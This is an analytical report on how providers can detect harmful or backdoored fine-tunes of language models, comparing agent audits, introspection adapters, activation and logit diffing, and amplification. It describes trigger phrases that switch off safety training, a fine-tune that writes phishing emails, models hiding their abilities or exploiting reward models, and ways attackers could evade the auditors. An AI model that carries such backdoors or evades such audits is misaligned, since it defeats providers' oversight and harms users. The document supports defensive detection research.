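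The training file supplies that missing information. In one audit, the agent noticed an instruction that recurred in the training examples and put it before a request for a phishing email. The base model refused, but the fine-tuned model wrote the email. In another audit, the agent worked out that a particular marker at the start of a message switched off the model's safety training. When a model has a trigger, reading the file can raise the share of the agent's prompts that are relevant from almost zero to nearly all.

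The agent also needs to test the models, because a strange instruction in the training file may be harmless, or the training may have failed to teach it. Letting it ask the models a few handwritten questions did not help much, and it caught slightly less than with the data alone. Detection rose to 47.7% when the agent could rewrite all 330 benchmark requests in the form it had found and compare how often each model complied.

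Reading examples one at a time is a poor way to find a few bad ones. One harmful model's training file was 99% ordinary data, and an agent that viewed 20 random examples would have had an 18% chance of seeing a bad one. The summary of the whole file revealed what the agent otherwise missed. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nearly 11% of the ordinary data set used to make that file and none of the harmful examples. Some harmful training sets contain no example that looks suspicious by itself, and the agent did worst on a file that gave no hint of the harm.

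The results also depended on which model did the auditing. With data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rated harmless models sensibly but could not elicit harmful behavior from the harmful ones. Egler and colleagues did not use Anthropic's stronger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. Newer models may well be better auditors, provided that their safety training doesn't make them refuse the task.

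### A result that rests on one audit

With all the tools, the agent gave a score of 9 or more to 90 of the 160 harmful audits, a detection rate of 56.2%. It also gave one of the 100 harmless audits a score that high, a false positive rate of 1%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false positive would leave only ten harmful audits flagged and reduce detection to 6.2%.

The row above it in the table is just as sensitive. Without Python, the same agent caught 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate. Access to Python is unlikely to have made it 13 times better. A few harmless audits probably received very high scores in one setup but not the other. At a 5% false positive rate, where one or two audits matter less, the two setups caught nearly the same share, 59.5% and 60.1%.

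One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.2% to 5.4%, using the same 95% interval as Lamerton and Roger. That range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models, each audited repeatedly. A provider's customers would train thousands of different models, some more unusual than one that writes Kashmiri. The researchers also chose the threshold and the best of nine sets of tools after seeing the scores from these audits, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new models.

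The agents rank differently on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one. It is 81.1% for the agent with all the tools, 84.9% for the agent with only the training data, and 86.5% for the agent with the data, questions and adapted benchmark. Extra tools raised the scores of harmful models, but also those of some harmless ones.

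Several of the suspicions about harmless models had some basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent thought the protein model was giving out false medical information. The teaching examples contained exploitable security flaws. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can talk even a harmless model into a bad answer. If the same trick also works on the base model, the fine-tuning did not cause the bad answer.

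Repeating the audit made the result much steadier. In a simpler setup with only data and questions, Egler and colleagues audited a model ten times and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score. This caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single auditor can fixate on one odd example, but the reviewer can see that the other nine did not treat it as a problem.

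A single agent with data, questions and the adapted benchmark did almost as well, at 45.3% with no false alarms, and needed only one audit. Either figure is a better guide for a provider than 56.2%. Still, no false alarms in 100 audits would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%.

### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Even if the false positive rate really is 1%, most alarms will be false, because most customers are honest. Let $\pi$ be the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged jobs that are really malicious is

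$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which ten are malicious. With $d = 56.2\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the agent catches about six of the ten and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs, so about one flagged job in 19 is malicious. That share depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. The next table shows this for the range of rates consistent with Egler and colleagues' result, and for one lower rate.

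| True false positive rate | Malicious jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Malicious share of flagged jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 6 | about 5 | 53% |
| 0.2% | about 6 | about 20 | 22% |
| 1% | about 6 | about 100 | 5% |
| 5.4% | about 6 | about 540 | 1% |

Even if an agent caught all ten malicious jobs, at a 1% false positive rate ten of every 11 jobs it flagged would still be harmless. To show that the false positive rate was below 0.05%, the researchers would need to run about 7,700 audits of harmless models without a false alarm, preferably on thousands of different models.

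The share of malicious jobs is a guess, and nobody outside the providers knows the true figure. If it were one in 100, about 36% of flagged jobs would be malicious, and an alarm would be a strong reason to look closer.

The harm from 100 false alarms depends on what the provider does next. Automatically blocking 100 honest customers would be hard to justify, but having a person review 106 jobs may be reasonable, particularly because the agent explains why it flagged them. If the agent claims that a certain phrase makes the model dangerous, the reviewer can send both models the same requests with and without the phrase. If the test confirms the claim, that is much stronger evidence than a risk score of 9.

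A second automatic audit of the flagged jobs would remove fewer false alarms than an independent check would, because a model that looks suspicious to one agent for a specific reason, like the protein model, will probably look suspicious to the next one too. If the two audits were independent, a 1% false positive rate would fall to 0.01%.

Malicious customers can also try again. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of being caught, someone who submits the same file from three accounts has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. The 56.2% is also an average over eight kinds of attack, and an attacker would choose one that the agent catches less often. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade the agent. Their attempts to distract it with misleading training data failed, though they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

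An audit with data and questions took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average $120 that Egler and colleagues paid for a fine-tune. Auditing 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000, and running ten audits and adding a reviewer for each job would cost more than $100,000. But an audit can cost more than a small job. Training on the ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails cost less than 20 cents, so an audit would cost at least five times as much.

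### Why the score says little about a slant

Egler and colleagues confirmed that all eight harmful models were harmful by getting them to answer HEx-PHI requests, written in whatever form each model had learned to accept. The test therefore measures how well the agent finds models that will help with crimes or violence under some condition. None of the eight misbehaves only toward one person, so the 56.2% can't be applied to the news chatbot or the Clinton models.

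The agent might do better or worse on such a model. In its favor, it has the training file, where the mayor's name would appear, and can ask both models about her. It is also instructed to consider whether the model answers harmless requests in harmful ways and whether the misbehavior is limited to one subject.

But it could easily miss the mayor. If 30 of the 2,000 examples concerned her, an agent that viewed 20 at random would have about a 26% chance of seeing one, and it might not flag a polite paragraph about a fraud inquiry. The model that summarizes the whole file would read all 30, but it is instructed to look for examples that could override the safety training, and none of the 30 would. The benchmark doesn't help, adapted or not, because its requests are about crimes and other general harms.

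Even an agent that discovered the lies might score the model too low to flag it. On its scale, 9 and 10 are for severe failures across several subjects. A model with clear and systematic problems gets a 7 or 8, and one that misbehaves only in specific contexts fits a 5 or 6. At the threshold of 9 used for the 56.2% figure, the news chatbot could pass even if the agent's report described its fault correctly.

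Lowering the threshold would catch the narrowly misbehaving model but would also flag many more harmless ones. A better remedy would be a separate score for faults confined to one subject, with its own threshold. The provider would have to set that threshold using harmless models that also treat particular subjects differently, such as a political party's campaign assistant or a bank's chatbot that prefers the bank's own products. None of Egler and colleagues' five harmless models does this.

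### Other ways to find what the training added

A provider could try to get the fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned, instead of guessing what to ask. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy report its habit when asked. A provider could add the same adapter to a customer's model and ask it the same question, without looking at the training file.

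They tried this on nine models that accepted harmful requests only in a disguised form, like some of the models that Egler and colleagues audited. A second model condensed the answers into five guesses. Across five runs on each of the nine models, at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the models. The adapter's training had included no models of this kind. Its answers described the models' compliance with harmful requests but did not mention the disguise, so a tester would learn what was wrong but not when it happened.

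The 57.8% can't be compared with Egler and colleagues' 56.2% because, like the success rates on AuditBench, it doesn't account for false alarms. The adapter does produce false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of its answers reported such hiding, but so did 15.8% of its answers about similar AuditBench models, which had other planted behaviors and weren't hiding abilities.

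On the 56 AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter found the planted behavior in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for varied text completion, so the lead may be very small. The adapter named symptoms well but explained them badly. On a Llama version of Anthropic's chatbot that exploits 52 supposed mistakes in reward models, it named 16 of the 52 but never the goal behind them.

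Another approach relies on the fact that a model quickly relearns what it has already partly learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests this on five small-scale cases, each pairing a model that showed a bad habit only in narrow circumstances with a control model that lacked the habit. The researchers briefly trained both models on 450 blatant examples of the habit, updating only 5% of their weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit began to show it everywhere sooner than the control did.

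The tester doesn't need to know the activation condition to run this test. Not knowing it was the main obstacle in the search for Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty. But she has to suspect the habit, since she must write examples of it. She also needs a suitable control. The base model may not be one, because a model fine-tuned honestly on local news might also learn to criticize the mayor faster than its base.

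Other researchers compare the two models' internals instead of their answers. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) did this on small models and perfectly separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the method on larger models in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, and it ranked a harmful fine-tune above a harmless one only 66% to 73% of the time.

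## Reading the change from activations and token probabilities

A customer can compare only the answers of a fine-tuned model and its base, so she has to ask the right questions. A provider has both models' weights, so it can also compare the calculations that produce the answers. Those calculations may differ even on text unrelated to the mayor, in which case the provider can detect the change without guessing what to ask.

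A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model turns the last layer's activations into scores, called logits, for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 to 200,000 of them, and then converts the logits into probabilities. An answer shows only the token the model picked at each step. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the change would be visible in the probabilities, but a person reading answers might never see that token.

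A single activation usually has no clear meaning, so researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds the whole list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, where an entry might stand for refusals or for baking. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding.

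In AuditBench, tools that read one model's activations helped the investigating agent less than varied prompts did. The methods below compare two models instead.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 pieces of web text. At the middle layer, they recorded the activations for each of the first five tokens, subtracted the base model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged over all the texts. For token position $j$ and $N$ texts, the result is

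$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_n)\right).$$

Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a particular text, leaving a shift that occurs in the fine-tuned model regardless of the input.

Minder and colleagues read this shift in two ways. First, they converted it into a list of the tokens the model associates with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added an enlarged copy of the shift to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, a technique called steering. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

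They tried the method on 33 models with planted behaviors, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, and six gave bad advice. Another six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and steered answers, sent both models a limited number of prompts, and described the purpose of the training. A grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

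| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Models scored 2 or more | Models scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the differences alone than with 50 prompts and no differences. But a score of 2 is easy to reach. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the agent only had to report that the training concerned baking.

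The cat model is the most useful example for a provider. Its training file contained only sequences of numbers, so a person or filter reading it would have found nothing about cats. The activation differences still gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. Draganov and colleagues' filters had failed on similar data.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training example has the same subject, a model can lower its error by always leaning toward that subject. To test this, they replaced the shifted part of the activations with the base model's. The fine-tuned models then made larger errors on their training documents, but two of the three tested made smaller errors on ordinary web text.

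### Learned features that changed

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models. It learns one dictionary of features, but each feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. If the vectors are about equally long, both models use the feature. If the fine-tuned model's vector is much longer, fine-tuning probably added or strengthened the feature.

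Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. They can use only a few features at a time, and a rare change adds so little to the total error that they spend these features on what both models do constantly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also added a term to the training objective:

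$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ records how active each reserved feature is, and the two matrices $W$ hold the features' vectors for each model. The term is small only if the reserved features account for the difference between the models. To make differences more common in the training text, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran both models over all the answers.

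They tested this on ten models with planted behaviors, of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. For each one, they steered with the three features that differed most between the models. They counted a success if a feature could bring out or suppress the planted behavior and the texts that most strongly activated it matched that behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best older crosscoder succeeded on six. Ten models is a small sample, and if the two methods were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that one of them would win all four cases where they differed.

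For the models trained on bad advice, the method found a feature linked to the harmful behavior itself, not just to a topic. Strengthening it in the base model made that model give harmful advice too, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made the harmful advice milder. The feature linked to the liking for cats had weaker effects. Strengthening it in the base model made that model talk more about animals in general.

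Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of whole models, but they use the term for a fine-tuned model in which the method finds no working feature, which is normally called a miss. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama is closer to a test for false alarms. Every reserved feature was almost equally strong in both copies, so the method did not produce a spurious difference. But a provider would need to know how often the method finds something alarming when comparing a base model with a harmless model that does differ from it, such as a bank's assistant.

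Compute is another obstacle, because each comparison needs a new dictionary trained on about 200 million tokens. By default, the researchers included some of the fine-tuning data in that training, though leaving it out made no real difference on the two kinds of model where they tried it.

### Tokens that became more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the logits of the base and fine-tuned models. The paper suggests running both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, the method subtracts the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear among these 100. With a vocabulary of at least 100,000 tokens, a token picked at random would appear among the 100 at no more than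 0.1% of positions on average.

They tried this on an open copy of the chatbot from Anthropic's auditing game. The chatbot exploits 52 invented mistakes in reward models. The table shows some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Text given to both models | Token | Share of positions | Related invented mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | Lower scores for one kind of code in the Kotlin language |
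| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | Higher scores for recipes with chocolate |
| Web pages | decimal | 10.8% | Higher scores for numbers with a decimal place |
| Reasoning in several languages | color | 16.8% | Higher scores for Spanish answers that mention a color |
| School math problems | odds | 14.5% | A preference about writing probabilities as odds |

On web pages, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 mistakes. The top token was "AI", which reflects what the mistakes have in common. The chocolate mistake showed up without anyone asking the model for a recipe. However, the color words appeared only when the text was multilingual, so the tester's choice of text still matters. For the town's news chatbot, a provider could use local news articles or the questions in the customer's file, where the mayor would come up more often than on random web pages.

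A customer's model may have changed in several ways at once. Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group consisted of baking words, another mostly of programming words, and a third of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. For the bank's assistant, the same step might separate the pension fund from the bank's product names, but Kocher and colleagues did not test anything like that.

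### Exaggerating the change

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, uses the same subtraction to generate text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) defines the amplified logits as

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the training and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. The tester draws the next token from the amplified logits, recalculates both models' logits with that token included, and repeats.

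Suppose the next word about the mayor can only be "honest" or "corrupt". The base model picks "corrupt" one time in 10,000 and the fine-tuned model one time in 1,000, so fine-tuning has multiplied the odds by about ten. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies them by about ten again, so "corrupt" appears about one time in 100. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the extra factor is only about two, which gives about one time in 500, but these factors multiply over a sentence. If a false claim takes five unlikely words and each becomes twice as likely, the whole claim becomes about 32 times as likely.

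Goodfire tried this on small models in three situations.

| Situation | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | Strength $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to a marriage question, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Fixed hostile reply without its trigger, in a model trained to give it only with the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| Compliance with one harmful request, after 5% of a training run | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

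In the first situation, a tester who read 100 ordinary answers would have about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. With amplification, the chance would be about 97%.

Amplified answers don't show how often a fault occurs in normal use. The model in the last row complied one time in 100 without amplification at the end of its training run, less often than the amplified version had after 5% of the run. In the example about the mayor, $\alpha = 3$ would make "corrupt" appear about half the time. The right $\alpha$ depends on how much training changed the model, and too high a value produces incoherent text. The labels also need checking. One of the marriage answers Goodfire published as harmful suggested getting a gun, but another suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

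The trigger result depends on the model occasionally giving its hostile reply without the trigger, which Goodfire notes a perfectly trained model of this kind would never do. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models differed very little from their base models on ordinary chat, so amplifying those differences might not reveal much about them either.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, combined nearly the same formula with text completion. They gave the amplified model an opening such as "The" or "In", or nothing, and let it continue. For each of the 20 false-fact models from the activation study, a language model wrote a description from 50 such texts, and a strict grader scored it for exact names and numbers. The average score was at least 4 out of 5 on 16 models, and the method beat activation differences on 19. It took about 17 seconds per model on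 average, compared with about 48 minutes for activation differences.

### Whether realistic training leaves the same traces

Most of these test models were trained on data about a single subject. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post by researchers who build such models, argues that this can make them misleading, because the model may think about that subject everywhere and what it learns may be fragile. The post describes models with planted false facts that were too easy to audit because they mentioned those facts even in conversations only loosely related to them. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, new models still believed their false fact, but it was less prominent.

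Minder and colleagues tested this objection on their own method by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to a fixed set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents clearly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average score was no higher than 2 on any model. The smallest Llama lost its traces almost immediately, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of their false beliefs, so a model can believe something false after most of the trace is gone. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

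Diff Mining did better on the same kind of mixture. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on a small Qwen model trained on the cake facts, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every dilution, up to two web texts per document. But they tested only the version of the activation method that reads the differences with a tool called the logit lens, and Minder and colleagues had got better results with another tool. The added web text also often raised the probability of pornographic words, which an auditor could easily mistake for a planted fault.

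The other mixed tests are harder to compare. Brzozowski and colleagues' method identified all four data sets in a model trained on a mixture of them, but these were all reasoning exercises, with no unrelated text to hide them. Goodfire's file with 5% bad medical advice is closer to a real customer's file with a few bad examples. But bad medical advice tends to make a model misbehave on other topics too, so a question about marriage could expose the problem.

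Even at the greatest dilution Kocher and colleagues tested, a third of the training data was about the planted subject. The hostile examples in Pelrine and colleagues' Clinton files made up a far smaller share, and so would the examples about the mayor in the news chatbot's file. The rest of the chatbot's file would be about local news, so comparing the chatbot with its base would probably return words about local news, and words about the mayor might be far down the list.

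The objection is weaker when the misbehavior makes up most of the training file. The forum post itself points out that customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service train on narrow data, so the artificial test models are fairly realistic for them. A customer who trains a model entirely on advice to buy one fund would probably leave a trace as clear as the one the cake documents left.

Another weakness is that results can depend on the form of the training data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method that keeps only the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix. On AuditBench, the method greatly improved detection for models trained on documents describing their behavior but hardly helped for models trained on example conversations, the kind of data that customers upload.

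OpenAI expects a similar problem with learned features. On its alignment blog, it compared two ways of choosing features that might explain a model's misbehavior. One chose the features whose activations had changed most, and the other used attribution, which estimates each feature's influence on the output. Choosing by activation change found fewer features that could steer the misbehavior, and OpenAI expects it to find even fewer after broader fine-tuning.

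Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran the test closest to the news chatbot in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five hidden behaviors in a 4-billion-parameter model, including a negative view of a single person. Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried on the original versions of these models. They also trained versions to evade detection, and no method withstood every kind of evasion. They judged each method by how high it ranked a word that named the behavior, which they knew in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice that word in the list without knowing it mattered.

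### From the subject to the harm

Knowing the topic of a model's training doesn't show whether the model does harm. "Stocks", "options" and "investments" would also describe an honest financial adviser's training. If "mayor" and "fraud" became more probable in the news chatbot, somebody might have planted a lie, or the town might have had a real fraud case. When Minder and colleagues' agent had only the differences and could not question the models, it recognized the bad advice or something odd in just three of the six models trained to give bad advice.

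Petrowitsch and colleagues built controls for this problem. For each hidden behavior, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when they compared the suspect only with its base, but not when they also compared it with the control. One method ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, which had learned nothing harmful. A provider could build such a control by having the base model answer the customer's prompts and training a second copy on those answers. This would roughly double the training cost for each job it checked.

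The methods can also expose accidents in the training data. Brzozowski and colleagues' texts kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model and the chair of a drug committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and used her repeatedly. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of those documents. An auditor who knew nothing about the documents might reasonably have suspected that somebody had planted her.

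*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes its method as a first step toward discovery that needs rigorous validation afterwards. That validation could be topic-specific probing, which was difficult mainly because the tester didn't know whom to ask about. Suppose a comparison of the chatbot with its base model gave 20 candidate subjects, including the mayor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in negative answers from 5% to 30%, with the significance threshold corrected for 20 tests, the tester would need about 75 questions per subject for each model. A provider could generate and rate those 3,000 answers automatically.

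Steering is a quicker but rougher check. If strengthening a feature makes the model give dangerous advice, the feature is clearly connected to harm. But Kassem and colleagues could also produce this behavior by steering the base model, which did not normally show it. Steering therefore shows what a model can be made to do, but finding out what its users would get requires looking at its ordinary answers.

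### Who can run these comparisons

Anyone can apply these methods to an open model if its base is also public. For a closed model such as GPT-4.1, only the company that holds the weights, or an auditor it gives access to, can do so. Diff Mining and amplification don't require the weights, but they need both models' scores for the whole vocabulary at every step. A service that returns only text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens, doesn't provide these scores.

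Some developers are already interested in such comparisons for their own models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks test for risks people have already thought of, and that a new model may have others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kocher and colleagues cite, has a section on amplifying logit differences, so the company has apparently tried this on one of its own closed models.

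A provider of hosted fine-tuning could run Diff Mining on every job, since 30,000 positions take little computation. The provider already has the customer's file, so the comparison would mostly repeat what the file shows, except in cases like the cat model. An outside auditor who isn't allowed to see the file would learn more. The provider could run the comparison and send the auditor only the ranked tokens, not the weights. Even the tokens could breach a customer's confidentiality. Sharing full texts would be riskier, because Brzozowski and colleagues recovered exact drug names and vote counts from models without seeing the training data.
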